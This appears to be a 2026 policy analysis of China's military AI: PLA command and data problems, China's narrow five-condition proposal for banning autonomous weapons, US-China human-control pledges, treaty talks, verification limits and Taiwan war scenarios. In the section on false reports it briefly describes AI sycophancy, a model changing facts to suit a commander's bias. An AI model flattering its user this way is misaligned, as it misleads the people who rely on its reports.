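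The Party could delegate only some decisions to attack. For example, it could let a battalion destroy drones and rocket launchers inside a marked area for two hours, but still decide on every attack on a foreign warship itself. A change of that size looks possible within a few years, and it would show up in exercises before it did in speeches. The sign of it would be a commander who still has his post a year after his battalion made a mistaken strike without asking permission.

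### Could AI centralize command further?

The same network that informs a company commander can show a general in Beijing the feed from the company's drone. Headquarters used to have to delegate partly because they could not follow hundreds of small fights at once. Software that can sort hundreds of targets reduces the need to delegate, so AI could move decisions up the chain of command as easily as down.

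Xi may find that attractive. In March 2026, the CSET researchers who link decision-support software to weaknesses in the officer corps also argued that China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command. Lim agrees that the purges and the investment in AI come from this distrust, but doubts that the substitution will work.

Lim searched more than 145,000 articles that the PLA's newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly gave human commanders the final decision over AI, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim found almost no support for replacing commanders with AI. Writers defended keeping them mainly on military grounds, such as that an algorithm cannot be held responsible for a war. These arguments outnumbered appeals to Party control by more than 20 to one.

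Most of the rise from 45 to 153 came from the newspaper writing more about AI in command, since articles linking the two roughly tripled over the same years. Lim also counted keywords instead of reading every article closely, and acknowledges that an official newspaper cannot show what officers privately think. The counts do show that the PLA has kept to its public position for years while its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

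Centralized command by AI would also have a military weakness, because it fails when communications links fail. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States attack the PLA's networks in wartime to create uncertainty and widen divisions between commanders and commissars. A company that had learned to wait for orders from a distant headquarters would then stop receiving them and would not be used to acting on its own.

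### No major war since 1979

China last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. A soldier who was 20 then would be 67 in 2026, so almost everyone now serving has learned about large-scale war from books and exercises. Lim describes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli as the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience.

The long peace also leaves the PLA short of combat data. China can collect plenty of recordings of foreign ships and aircraft on patrol, which help teach software to recognise a destroyer. But in war a destroyer would switch off its radar, change its route, release decoys and jam the sensor looking for it, and peacetime recordings contain few examples of this. They also cannot show how fast a brigade uses up drones and ammunition under fire, or how often exhausted officers misread a screen.

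Studying the war in Ukraine helps, but the PLA sees it mostly through published reports and films, which show successful attacks more often than failures. The PLA lacks the complete logs that a fighting army keeps. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) describes how China has turned to detailed wargames, predictive models and planning by algorithm as a substitute for combat experience, and warns that this creates new risks. One is that the simulators inherit their designers' errors, and few if any of those designers have seen a major war.

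Simulation has also exposed a shortage of commanders. Researchers at the Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang built an "AI commander" to lead forces in large computer wargames because too few human commanders were available, according to The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, reports that the program copies the experience, thinking and personality of human commanders, and that the college confines it to the laboratory. The program can give students an opponent at any hour, but it copies the strengths and weaknesses of officers who have not fought a major war, so it cannot supply that experience.

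The PLA is short of technical specialists as well as commanders. An AI-equipped unit needs people who can label data, repair a network under attack and recognise when a model is outside the conditions it was trained for. China's civilian AI companies compete for many of the same people. The PLA lists better military education and personnel policy among the purposes of its 2026 budget, but it publishes no figures showing how large the shortage is.

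### False reports, flattering machines

Some of the PLA's data is false, which is worse than having no data. In disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025, the CMC warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", which suggests the problem is not rare.

Suppose 70 of a brigade's 100 vehicles work, but it reports that 90 do. Planning software that relies on the report will assign tasks to 20 vehicles that cannot move. If many brigades exaggerate in the same way, the software will also treat 90 as normal and may flag an honest brigade as the problem. More computing power would not help, because every record the software could compare has the same error.

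Lim argues that the purges make this worse, since frightened officers report what their superiors want to hear. Planning, logistics and personnel software, which is meant to make up for poor commanders, would suffer most because it relies on such reports. Software that finds ships in satellite images doesn't need them and would suffer much less.

Lim found some 340 articles in the PLA's newspaper on AI and the quality of its data, including warnings that a model trained on unbalanced examples could direct fire at secondary targets. Mentions of "data fabrication" rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. Yet no article connected false reports made under political pressure to the data that military AI learns from. Officers may not have noticed the connection, or they may know that they cannot print it, and in either case they cannot work on the problem openly.

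Lim is convincing about incentives but does not measure the damage. The PLA could also avoid some of that damage by collecting data automatically. A sensor on an engine records whether the vehicle started, and a range computer records where a missile landed. These records are harder to fake than a form, but someone still has to be willing to pass on a bad result.

Language models add another risk when they present information to the commander. In June 2026 the PLA's newspaper called AI sycophancy, in which a model changes facts to suit its user's bias, a "severe threat", according to *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). A commander who expects a quick victory might hear the same optimistic answer from the staff and the software, and take the software's answer as confirmation that the staff are right.

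### Services that do not connect

A navy radar and an army missile launcher can each work perfectly but fail to work together if they use different radio frequencies, encryption, map coordinates or names for the same kind of target. Differences between clocks also cause errors. If two radars' clocks differ by two seconds, an aircraft flying at 900 km/h will appear in two places 500 metres apart, and software may count it as two aircraft.

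Separate purchasing causes much of this. Each service buys what suits its own tasks, and the equipment stays in use for decades. Engineers can write software that translates between two systems, but connecting each of ten systems with different formats to all the others takes 45 such links. With a common standard, it takes only ten, one for each system. Brigades create a similar problem among troops when each invents its own counter-drone methods.

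Chai and Hsieh point out that no country can afford to give all its units the newest equipment at once, so old and new systems have to work together. They cite the Kosovo war of 1999, when the gap between American and allied equipment hampered joint air operations despite half a century of NATO standardization. They find it telling that when China's defence ministry announced in 2020 that mechanization was basically complete and informatization well advanced, it did not claim to have successfully merged the two.

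Chinese officials and experts have admitted related weaknesses. Since Hu Jintao's time the PLA has spoken of "two incompatibilities": its modernization is not enough to win an informatized war, and its abilities do not match its missions. Chai and Hsieh, writing in 2024, saw no fundamental breakthrough on either. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Chinese experts worry about how the PLA collects and manages data, about its best sensors, and about weak standards and testing. They doubt that its communications would survive an intense war. CSET notes that the US military seems to face some of the same difficulties. The comment in March 2026 that intelligentization had only just begun is consistent with these admissions, although such modesty can also help justify a larger budget.

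The PLA has made some progress in connecting its services. According to Global Times, a naval officer, Qi Weiguang, described a joint patrol far from the coast in which a large destroyer shared data in real time with an air force early-warning aircraft, naval observation posts and the army's long-range weapons. Jones and colleagues also expect the standing joint commands that China created over the past decade to improve cooperation. But they think that real joint operations also require changes in institutions and culture, and that the PLA could have serious trouble finding and striking targets it had not planned for. A patrol is an easy test of a network, because its organisers know which units will take part and can make sure beforehand that they connect. Qi's account does not mention jamming, or any ship or aircraft joining the network at short notice after another was lost.

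## What limits does China accept on weapons that decide for themselves?

Chinese officials said repeatedly in 2026 that people must always control AI, including in weapons, but the ban China has proposed at the United Nations would cover very few weapons. It would apply only to a weapon that meets five conditions at once, including that nobody can stop it and that it kills regardless of the target. A drone swarm that chooses its own targets would not be banned if an officer could call it back. China has also agreed with the United States that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a clearer but much narrower commitment.

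### What Chinese officials said in 2026

In its March statement, the defence ministry criticised Washington. A journalist asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that people must keep "primacy" and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). He objected to AI having too much influence over decisions about war and to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". The report does not mention how the PLA's own weapons meet that standard.

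Xi used similar words on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where foreign leaders and heads of international organisations were discussing AI governance. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he said AI must always be under human control. In the same passage he opposed "overstretching" national security in the field of AI, which was probably a complaint about American export controls. Xinhua's summary does not mention weapons. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a discussion among scholars, points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control or cybersecurity.

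Defence Minister Dong Jun spoke on 16 September at the Xiangshan Forum, a conference in Beijing where China hosts foreign defence officials and experts. He urged countries to strengthen their control over AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, and called for more talks, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (Feng and Li, 2026) lists six very general priorities from his speech, including multilateralism and common development.

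On 6 December, the day before the Zhuhai arms show opened, the PLA's air force held a seminar in Zhuhai on unmanned intelligent technology for representatives of more than 30 countries. An air force official urged countries to coordinate their rules and exchange experience, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026). The organisers showed products with "intelligent perception" and low-cost designs. Xinhua's account includes no limit on what an armed drone may do by itself.

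These statements are consistent, but they are too vague to give a drone designer much guidance. "Human control" might mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person can switch the drone off. The statements were also made to largely foreign audiences. Thirteen days after his speech in Shanghai, Xi told the Politburo to build an intelligent military system, but the official summary did not mention human control of weapons.

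### Five conditions for a ban

China has given more detail under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In December 2021 it submitted a paper there on developing, deploying and using military AI. China's disarmament ambassador called the paper the country's first proposal to regulate military AI (Xinhua, 2021).

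China proposed the five conditions in 2018 as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. An article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls that definition "somewhat narrow". China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which countries should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It uses the five conditions to describe the unacceptable group and suggests a treaty against weapons that meet "all of the five".

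The table applies them to three hypothetical weapons. The first is a swarm of armed drones that searches a valley for missile launchers and attacks them without human approval, though an officer watches and can recall it. The second is a drone without a radio that looks for enemy radars and dives into them. The third also has no radio and attacks anything warm.

| Condition | China's meaning | Swarm with recall | Radar hunter | Heat hunter |
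|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | enough explosive, and the means, to kill | yes | yes | yes |
| Autonomy | no human intervention or control during the whole task | no | yes | yes |
| Impossible to terminate | nobody can stop it once it has started | no | yes | yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | no | no | yes |
| Evolution | learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what people expect | no | no | no |
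| Conditions met | | 1 | 3 | 4 |

China's proposed ban would not cover the swarm, because an officer can recall it. The swarm is still an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. It would also fit the working description in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group (the GGE on LAWS), which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The Atlas swarm would likewise be an autonomous weapon outside China's ban if its software can attack without an order and its operator can recall the drones.

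The last condition would exclude the heat hunter from the ban because its software never changes, even though the drone would kill soldiers, farmers and cattle alike and nobody could stop it. It would still be illegal, since the laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. China's ban would add little to existing law because it covers only weapons that already break this rule. China would also give up little by accepting the ban, because a weapon that met all five conditions could turn on the army that launched it, and few commanders would want one.

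China wrote that the characteristics should include these five but need not be limited to them. If a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban further.

Recall is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If a drone flying at 100 km/h picks the wrong vehicle from 500 metres away, the officer has 18 seconds to notice the mistake and send the order, while dozens of other drones may be choosing targets too. If the enemy jams the radio, the order won't arrive. Engineers could program the drones to turn back whenever they lose contact, but then the enemy could defeat the swarm just by jamming it, so commanders would be tempted to turn that function off.

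The 2022 paper does not explain what should happen to a weapon that fits neither the banned group nor China's description of acceptable weapons, such as the radar hunter. That weapon is outside the banned group because it doesn't meet all five conditions. But China describes acceptable weapons as always under human control and says that people must be able to suspend them at any time, which is impossible with the radar hunter.

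In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako reads China's position as permissive. In his view, a weapon that fails to meet even one of the conditions can have a lot of autonomy as long as people are involved in some "appropriate" way. Mako worries mainly that such weapons could still break the laws of war, for instance by failing to recognise civilians in a crowded place, and that it would be hard to tell which commander was responsible. The Chinese paper's wording on acceptable weapons is somewhat stricter than he suggests, but it would matter only if a government chose to enforce it on itself.

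### China's reasons

In its 2022 paper, China argued that autonomy isn't harmful in itself. A weapon's task has several steps, from observing to acting, and a machine that does some of them alone will not necessarily attack indiscriminately. A reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without killing anyone. China feared that a general ban would weaken countries' legitimate defences and restrict peaceful uses of the same technology. It also expected a broader discussion to raise more disagreements and make any result less likely.

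The argument about defence is a good one, because a ban on every weapon that attacks without a person's approval would include the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. But diplomats could protect such guns without requiring all five conditions. They could exempt weapons that fire only at missiles. Or they could ban only weapons whose human control is inadequate for the circumstances, which 39 countries supported in September 2025, according to the Lieber Institute. China itself asked the expert group to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people, which would allow a much wider ban with sensible exceptions.

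China also has a military interest in keeping the ban narrow. Its 2022 paper says autonomy makes a weapon less dependent on people and helps it survive on the battlefield, which is much of what the PLA wants from its drones. In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW parties that November, China openly asks for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns". It can sincerely want both to prevent uncontrollable weapons and to protect its own programmes.

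This seems to contradict what Jiang and Xi said. If weapons must always be under human control, a weapon that nobody can stop should be unacceptable even if it never learns. The most likely explanation is that China would put only the extreme case into a treaty and leave everything else to national rules. The 2022 paper says that countries should choose their own measures for acceptable weapons, according to their "national situation".

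How strict a requirement for human control is depends on what a country counts as control. Specialists distinguish between a person "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a person "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Mako finds China's position closer to the second. Under that standard, the PLA could field the swarm in the table and still say people control it.

### Agreements with the United States

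On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden, then the US president, met Xi in Lima, Peru. The White House announced afterwards that both had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no legal force and did not provide for inspections, but it is more specific than most of what China has said about AI in war, because it applies to a particular weapon and a particular decision.

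The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country can still use AI to watch for incoming missiles, assess an attack or recommend a response. If software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and a leader ordered a nuclear strike because of it, the country would still have kept its promise, because a human made the decision.

The statement is nevertheless fairly credible, because each side has its own reasons to keep to it. No leader wants to lose control of nuclear weapons, and even PLA theorists who were willing to let AI run missile defence wanted people to decide on the use of weapons that kill on a large scale. With drone swarms, commanders have a reason to give up human control, because if their radio links are failing, they may lose the fight by insisting that a person approve each target.

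AI came up again when Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they still agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety.

The two governments described one detail of the visit differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Asked about this on 26 September, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The term matters little, but the difference is a reason for caution about agreements known mainly from the American side.

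That caution applies to the latest agreement. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

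If both governments stand by it, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement, since it would apply to conventional weapons too. But how much it covers depends mostly on what counts as "major". An attack on an aircraft carrier would surely count, but a swarm attack that destroys a few rocket launchers might not, even though thousands of such attacks could decide a war. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who orders a swarm into a valley is involved in whatever it does there. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

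The details may follow in an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which China and the United States agreed to draw up, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AI weapons would fit under that heading. A wider treaty looks less likely, because Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

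### Votes, signatures and the talks in Geneva

China says it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", a phrase its diplomats used at the UN General Assembly in October 2025. According to the Lieber Institute, this means countries must first agree on what these weapons are and which of them a treaty should cover. Those conditions are hard to meet, because settling both points would be much of the work of negotiating a treaty.

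In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution that urged faster progress towards rules on autonomous weapons. 156 countries voted for it, China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

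China has also stayed out of recent voluntary declarations. In 2023 it joined the first international call for responsible military AI, at a summit in The Hague, but it did not endorse the document from the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not. None of these documents is legally binding, so the main consequence of signing for China would have been awkward questions about its own weapons.

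The most important recent talks were at the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a compromise that would have allowed until 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its parties can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back during the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The proposed "protocol", which would have been binding, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still called for countries to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions. Russia objected to both, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention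 of prohibitions was gone.

The parties therefore agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. In practice, any country, including China, can still block binding rules in 2028.

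China was among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol this time, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the failure of the talks. This is some evidence that China would accept a treaty, but it does not show that its conditions have changed. A protocol that banned only weapons with all five characteristics would match what China suggested in 2022. Because Russia refused, China never had to say which wider bans it would accept.

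Keeping the talks in the CCW suits China for the same reason. China's 2025 paper called the convention "the most appropriate forum". The convention includes the main military powers, and a treaty without them would have little effect on the most advanced weapons, but no rule can pass there without China's consent. Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, and China's response to that would be a better test of its intentions than another statement in Geneva.

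### Rules inside the PLA

Little is publicly known about any binding rules on autonomous weapons inside the PLA. As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, China must check whether each new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances, under Article 36. Governments do not have to publish the results. According to the Lieber Institute article, China reveals very little about its reviews, and other major powers are not very different.

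At a seminar in July 2026, experts in China were still debating such basic questions as whether Article 36 reviews apply to autonomous weapons and what "meaningful human control" means, according to CISS (2026), a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The PLA may already have settled these questions in secret, even if scholars are still debating them.

In its 2022 paper, China wrote that people who develop and use autonomous weapons must be thoroughly trained and that countries should keep people involved throughout a weapon's life. This is advice to all governments, and no one can tell from it what PLA units have been ordered to do. The many articles in the PLA's newspaper about commanders keeping the final decision are not orders either.

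Secret rules probably exist, and they could be strict. A unit that trains with an armed drone needs instructions on who may release its weapons, and the Party, which is reluctant to let a battalion fire without permission, has good reason to be wary of letting software do so. But the Party worries about officers partly because they might be disloyal, which isn't a concern with a drone. The rules could also change in wartime, when the pressure to delegate would be greatest.

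### Why outsiders cannot check

Arms inspectors are used to counting and measuring objects such as missiles and launchers. But whether a human controls a drone may depend on a single software setting, which a crew could change after the inspectors left.

If inspectors watched 100 test attacks and an officer approved every one, they would know that the drone can work with human approval, but not that it always does. Reading the software would tell them more, but an army that showed its code to an enemy would also reveal how to jam or deceive the weapon. Part of the drone's behaviour comes from the parameters of its AI model, which inspectors cannot read like written instructions. They would also have to check that every drone in the force ran the version they had examined.

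Even an inspector who knew everything about a weapon's software could not tell how much control its operators have in practice. A force can officially require a human to approve each attack while its officers, with only seconds for each target, do little more than press a button. To find out, the inspector would have to watch real operations, which no army allows its enemies to do.

Compliance therefore depends mainly on each country assessing itself, as the Lieber Institute article points out, with limited outside oversight from bodies such as the Red Cross and UN fact-finding missions. China's 2022 and 2025 papers do not propose inspections. The 2022 paper suggests that countries exchange experience through case studies and workshops. These could spread good practice but would not reveal what a government wanted to hide.

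Countries could go somewhat further by keeping a protected record of who approved each attack, when, and on what evidence, and by agreeing to show the relevant part after an incident. A government could still refuse or say the record was lost, but if it had promised to keep one, the refusal would be informative. The record would also give the government's own investigators a better chance of finding out what went wrong.

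The clearest evidence might come from combat. Engineers can examine a captured drone's software, unless its makers encrypted it or programmed it to erase itself. Defenders can also watch what a swarm does after they jam its radio links. A drone that continues towards a vehicle it was already following may only have locked onto a target that a person chose. But if a drone finds and attacks a vehicle that came out of hiding after the jamming began, no operator can have approved that target.

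## How does China compare with the United States, and what would change in a war over Taiwan?

The United States is ahead of China in AI models, chip design and experience of using AI in combat. China has the larger drone industry and would fight a war over Taiwan close to its own bases. Cheap drones would probably make it harder for China to land troops and easier for it to maintain a blockade. Neither effect is certain, because the published war games and calculations barely test AI.

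### The two forces side by side

| Measure | China | United States | Quality of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on military AI and drones | $535.5 million in public AI-related contracts, 2023–2024 | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | poor: the sums cover different things |
| Unmanned systems in service | no published inventory | no total that matches a Chinese one | none possible |
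| AI models | close behind, with Chinese models in PLA tenders | the strongest models | good for public models, poor for military ones |
| AI chips | growing domestic supply, limited access to Nvidia's | the leading designs | good |
| Recent combat | no major war since 1979 | Venezuela and Iran, 2026 | good |
| Human control of weapons | general statements, no published internal rule | a published directive | fair for the rules, poor for practice |

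The American spending figure comes from the Pentagon's budget request for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and covers drone aircraft and vessels as well as software. The Chinese figure is CSET's total for contracts with published prices, which leaves out everything secret. On an annual basis, the American figure is about 50 times the Chinese one, which surely overstates the real difference in spending.

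China may spend more than the United States on military equipment of all kinds. A Washington defence consultancy reported in December 2026 that China's annual spending had overtaken America's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Such rankings can depend on how the analyst converts the currency. Suppose a drone costs 70,000 yuan in China and $20,000 in the United States. At seven yuan to the dollar, the Chinese drone costs $10,000, so China can buy the same number of identical drones for half the money. Defence consultancies often work for arms makers and governments, which may gain from a warning that a rival is spending more.

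American forces have far more recent combat experience. In the war with Iran they fired thousands of missiles and drones at bases, command centres and arms factories, as well as thousands of interceptors, according to CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* The war gave them combat data of a kind the PLA lacks.

It also used up weapons that the United States would need in the Pacific. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) concludes that the depleted American arsenal can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A count of missiles cannot establish that, because deterrence depends on what Chinese leaders believe about American strength and will. The report also recommends mass-producing cheap precision weapons, and a bleak view of the arsenal strengthens the argument for doing so.

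The two governments' positions on human control are closer than their rhetoric suggests. In January 2023 the Pentagon directed weapons designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its directive, like China's diplomatic papers, did not require a person to approve every target. But the American rule is public, so legislators and journalists can ask whether the armed forces follow it. Both countries have said that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, as have five of the other seven nuclear-armed states, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

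### The Pentagon's annual report

Congress requires the Pentagon to report on China's armed forces every year. The latest report, the 25th, came out on 23 December 2025. Erickson (2025) notes in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* that it concentrates on new developments instead of repeating earlier analysis.

According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon found that in 2024 China "tested essential components" of its options for invading Taiwan. It practised striking targets at sea and on land, attacking American forces in the Pacific and blocking access to important ports. The Pentagon also called the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable". The exercises are evidence of preparation more than of readiness, because carrying out all the parts of an invasion together against an enemy is much harder than practising them.

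The Pentagon has reasons both to overstate and to understate the threat from China. A serious threat helps it ask Congress for money, but it also answers to a president who wants calmer relations with Beijing. The 2025 edition of its annual report on China plays down earlier editions' language about a looming challenge and emphasises Donald Trump's efforts to stabilise ties, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The report's stated aim is to deter China "through strength, not confrontation", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’*.

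Findings that go against the softer tone are therefore somewhat more believable, including the warning about the homeland. Other findings partly fit that tone. The Pentagon estimated that China's nuclear warheads still numbered in the low 600s because production had slowed, but it still described a "massive nuclear expansion".

### A blockade

To blockade Taiwan, China would have to watch the island's ports and the surrounding sea for weeks or months. Drones suit this work because they can stay in the air for a long time while crews on the ground work in shifts. Software could compare radar tracks, radio signals and satellite images to find a tanker that had switched off its identification transmitter. Unmanned submarines could lay mines outside harbours.

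Drones would be less useful in a "quarantine", in which China's coast guard stops ships and claims to be enforcing Chinese law. Somebody still has to board and search the ships. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at the event covered in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war. China could present even heavily armed inspections as a domestic matter, since it claims Taiwan as its own territory.

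That event was mainly about a war game of a blockade in 2028, which CSIS played 26 times. In most of the games, the organisers fixed how far each side would escalate. China's actions ranged from boarding merchant ships to attacking American and Japanese forces. On the other side, Taiwan might be alone, the United States might only escort convoys, or American forces might strike the Chinese mainland. In five games the players decided for themselves how far to escalate. Some of those games became very violent, while in others the players found a way to limit the fighting.

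Each turn covered a week, and each game lasted up to 20 weeks. The organisers calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan, and how much electricity the island could generate with the fuel they brought. They also calculated what would happen if no ships got through.

| Situation | Taiwan's electricity, as a share of normal |
|---|---|
| Nothing gets through, extra stocks and preparation | 80% in week 8 |
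| Nothing gets through, more reliance on gas and renewables | 20% in week 8 |
| Nothing gets through, Taiwan's ordinary stocks | 20% in week 9 |
| China attacks ships offshore, the US escorts convoys | falls to 35%, then recovers fully by week 20 |

The recovery in the last case came with heavy losses on both sides. Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China's military losses were comparable. If China also bombed the power grid, Taiwan would struggle to keep electricity flowing however many ships arrived. The organisers concluded that Taiwan could not hold out without American help, but that a blockade would be damaging and risky for China.

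The results depended heavily on how Taiwan had prepared. If nothing got through, a Taiwan that had built up its stocks and made other preparations had four times as much electricity in week eight as one that had come to rely more on gas and renewables. American intervention mattered at least as much, and no model can predict whether a president would order it. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst on the panel, doubted that other countries would readily join, since many could send their ships further out to sea.

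AI was not one of the game's two main variables, but a simple calculation with invented figures suggests how it might matter. Suppose 100 merchant ships each try to make five deliveries, and China sinks 20% of the remaining ships on each trip. They make about 269 deliveries, and 33 ships survive. If better surveillance raises the losses to 30% a trip, deliveries fall to about 194 and only 17 ships survive. A modest improvement in finding ships would therefore add up over a long campaign, as would the benefit to the defenders if their drones found mines or scouted safer routes.

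Underwater drones could help either side in a conflict over Taiwan, and the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) argues that they could be critical. Small ones could watch for approaching ships or search for mines without risking a crew, though they would be hard to redirect once under way.

### A missile campaign

China would probably open a larger war with attacks on satellites, computer networks and navigation signals, followed by thousands of air and missile strikes. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this sequence and recommends that Taiwan's forces hide, move often and use decoys, because they could not stop most of the missiles.

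AI could help China most with targets that move. A missile can hit a known runway without AI, but a launcher on a lorry may have left before the missile arrives. If Taiwan had 100 launchers and 300 decoys, and the PLA could not tell them apart, it would need 400 missiles to hit everything once. Software that correctly rejected 200 decoys but mistook ten real launchers for decoys would cut that number to 190, though those ten launchers could still fire at the invasion fleet.

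Taiwan's defenders could respond by improving their decoys, for instance by making them emit heat or radio signals, and by keeping their radars off until needed. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that the PLA could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to search for launchers, but would have to fly more cautiously while Taiwan still had hidden air defences. Searching with unmanned aircraft would put fewer Chinese pilots at risk, which might make the PLA less cautious.

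Cyberattacks could also reach the United States. In July 2026, CSIS held an exercise in which members of Congress responded to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The organisers chose the attacks in advance, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely such attacks are or how well they would work.

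### A landing

The Taiwan Strait is about 170 km wide. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite one estimate that the Chinese navy's own ships can land about 19,000 troops in a single trip. The Allies landed more than 156,000 on the first day in Normandy. China would therefore have to use civilian ships as well and make repeated crossings, so if it lost a ship early, it would also lose all the trips that ship had yet to make.

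American officers call the idea of filling the Taiwan Strait with drones "Hellscape". The US command in the Pacific first used the name in August 2023, the month the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme to field thousands of expendable unmanned systems quickly. Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to adopt the idea for itself, because short-range drones are cheap and would already be on the island. Their plan divides the defence into four zones.

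| Distance from the beach | Proposed defence |
|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | long-range drones, drone boats, underwater drones and cruise missiles attack the fleet |
| 40 to 5 km | mines slow the landing craft, and groups of 15 to 20 drones attack them |
| 5 to 0 km | small drones, rockets and short-range missiles attack craft within sight |
| on the beach | small drones and mines stop troops from moving inland |

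By one estimate, a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles in the outer zone would damage about ten ships. The drones would damage only two or three of them, since the estimate assumes fairly low reliability and no satellite navigation. The missiles would damage another seven, partly because the drones would distract the defenders and use up their interceptors.

This is a calculation by advocates of the concept, not a war game with an opponent who responds. The result also depends on how many weapons get through. If each raid damaged ten ships and no ship were hit twice, damaging 50 ships would take 500 drones and 250 Harpoons. If half as many weapons got through, it would take 1,000 drones and 500 Harpoons. China's large warships alone number more than 140, so one raid would not stop an invasion, though many might.

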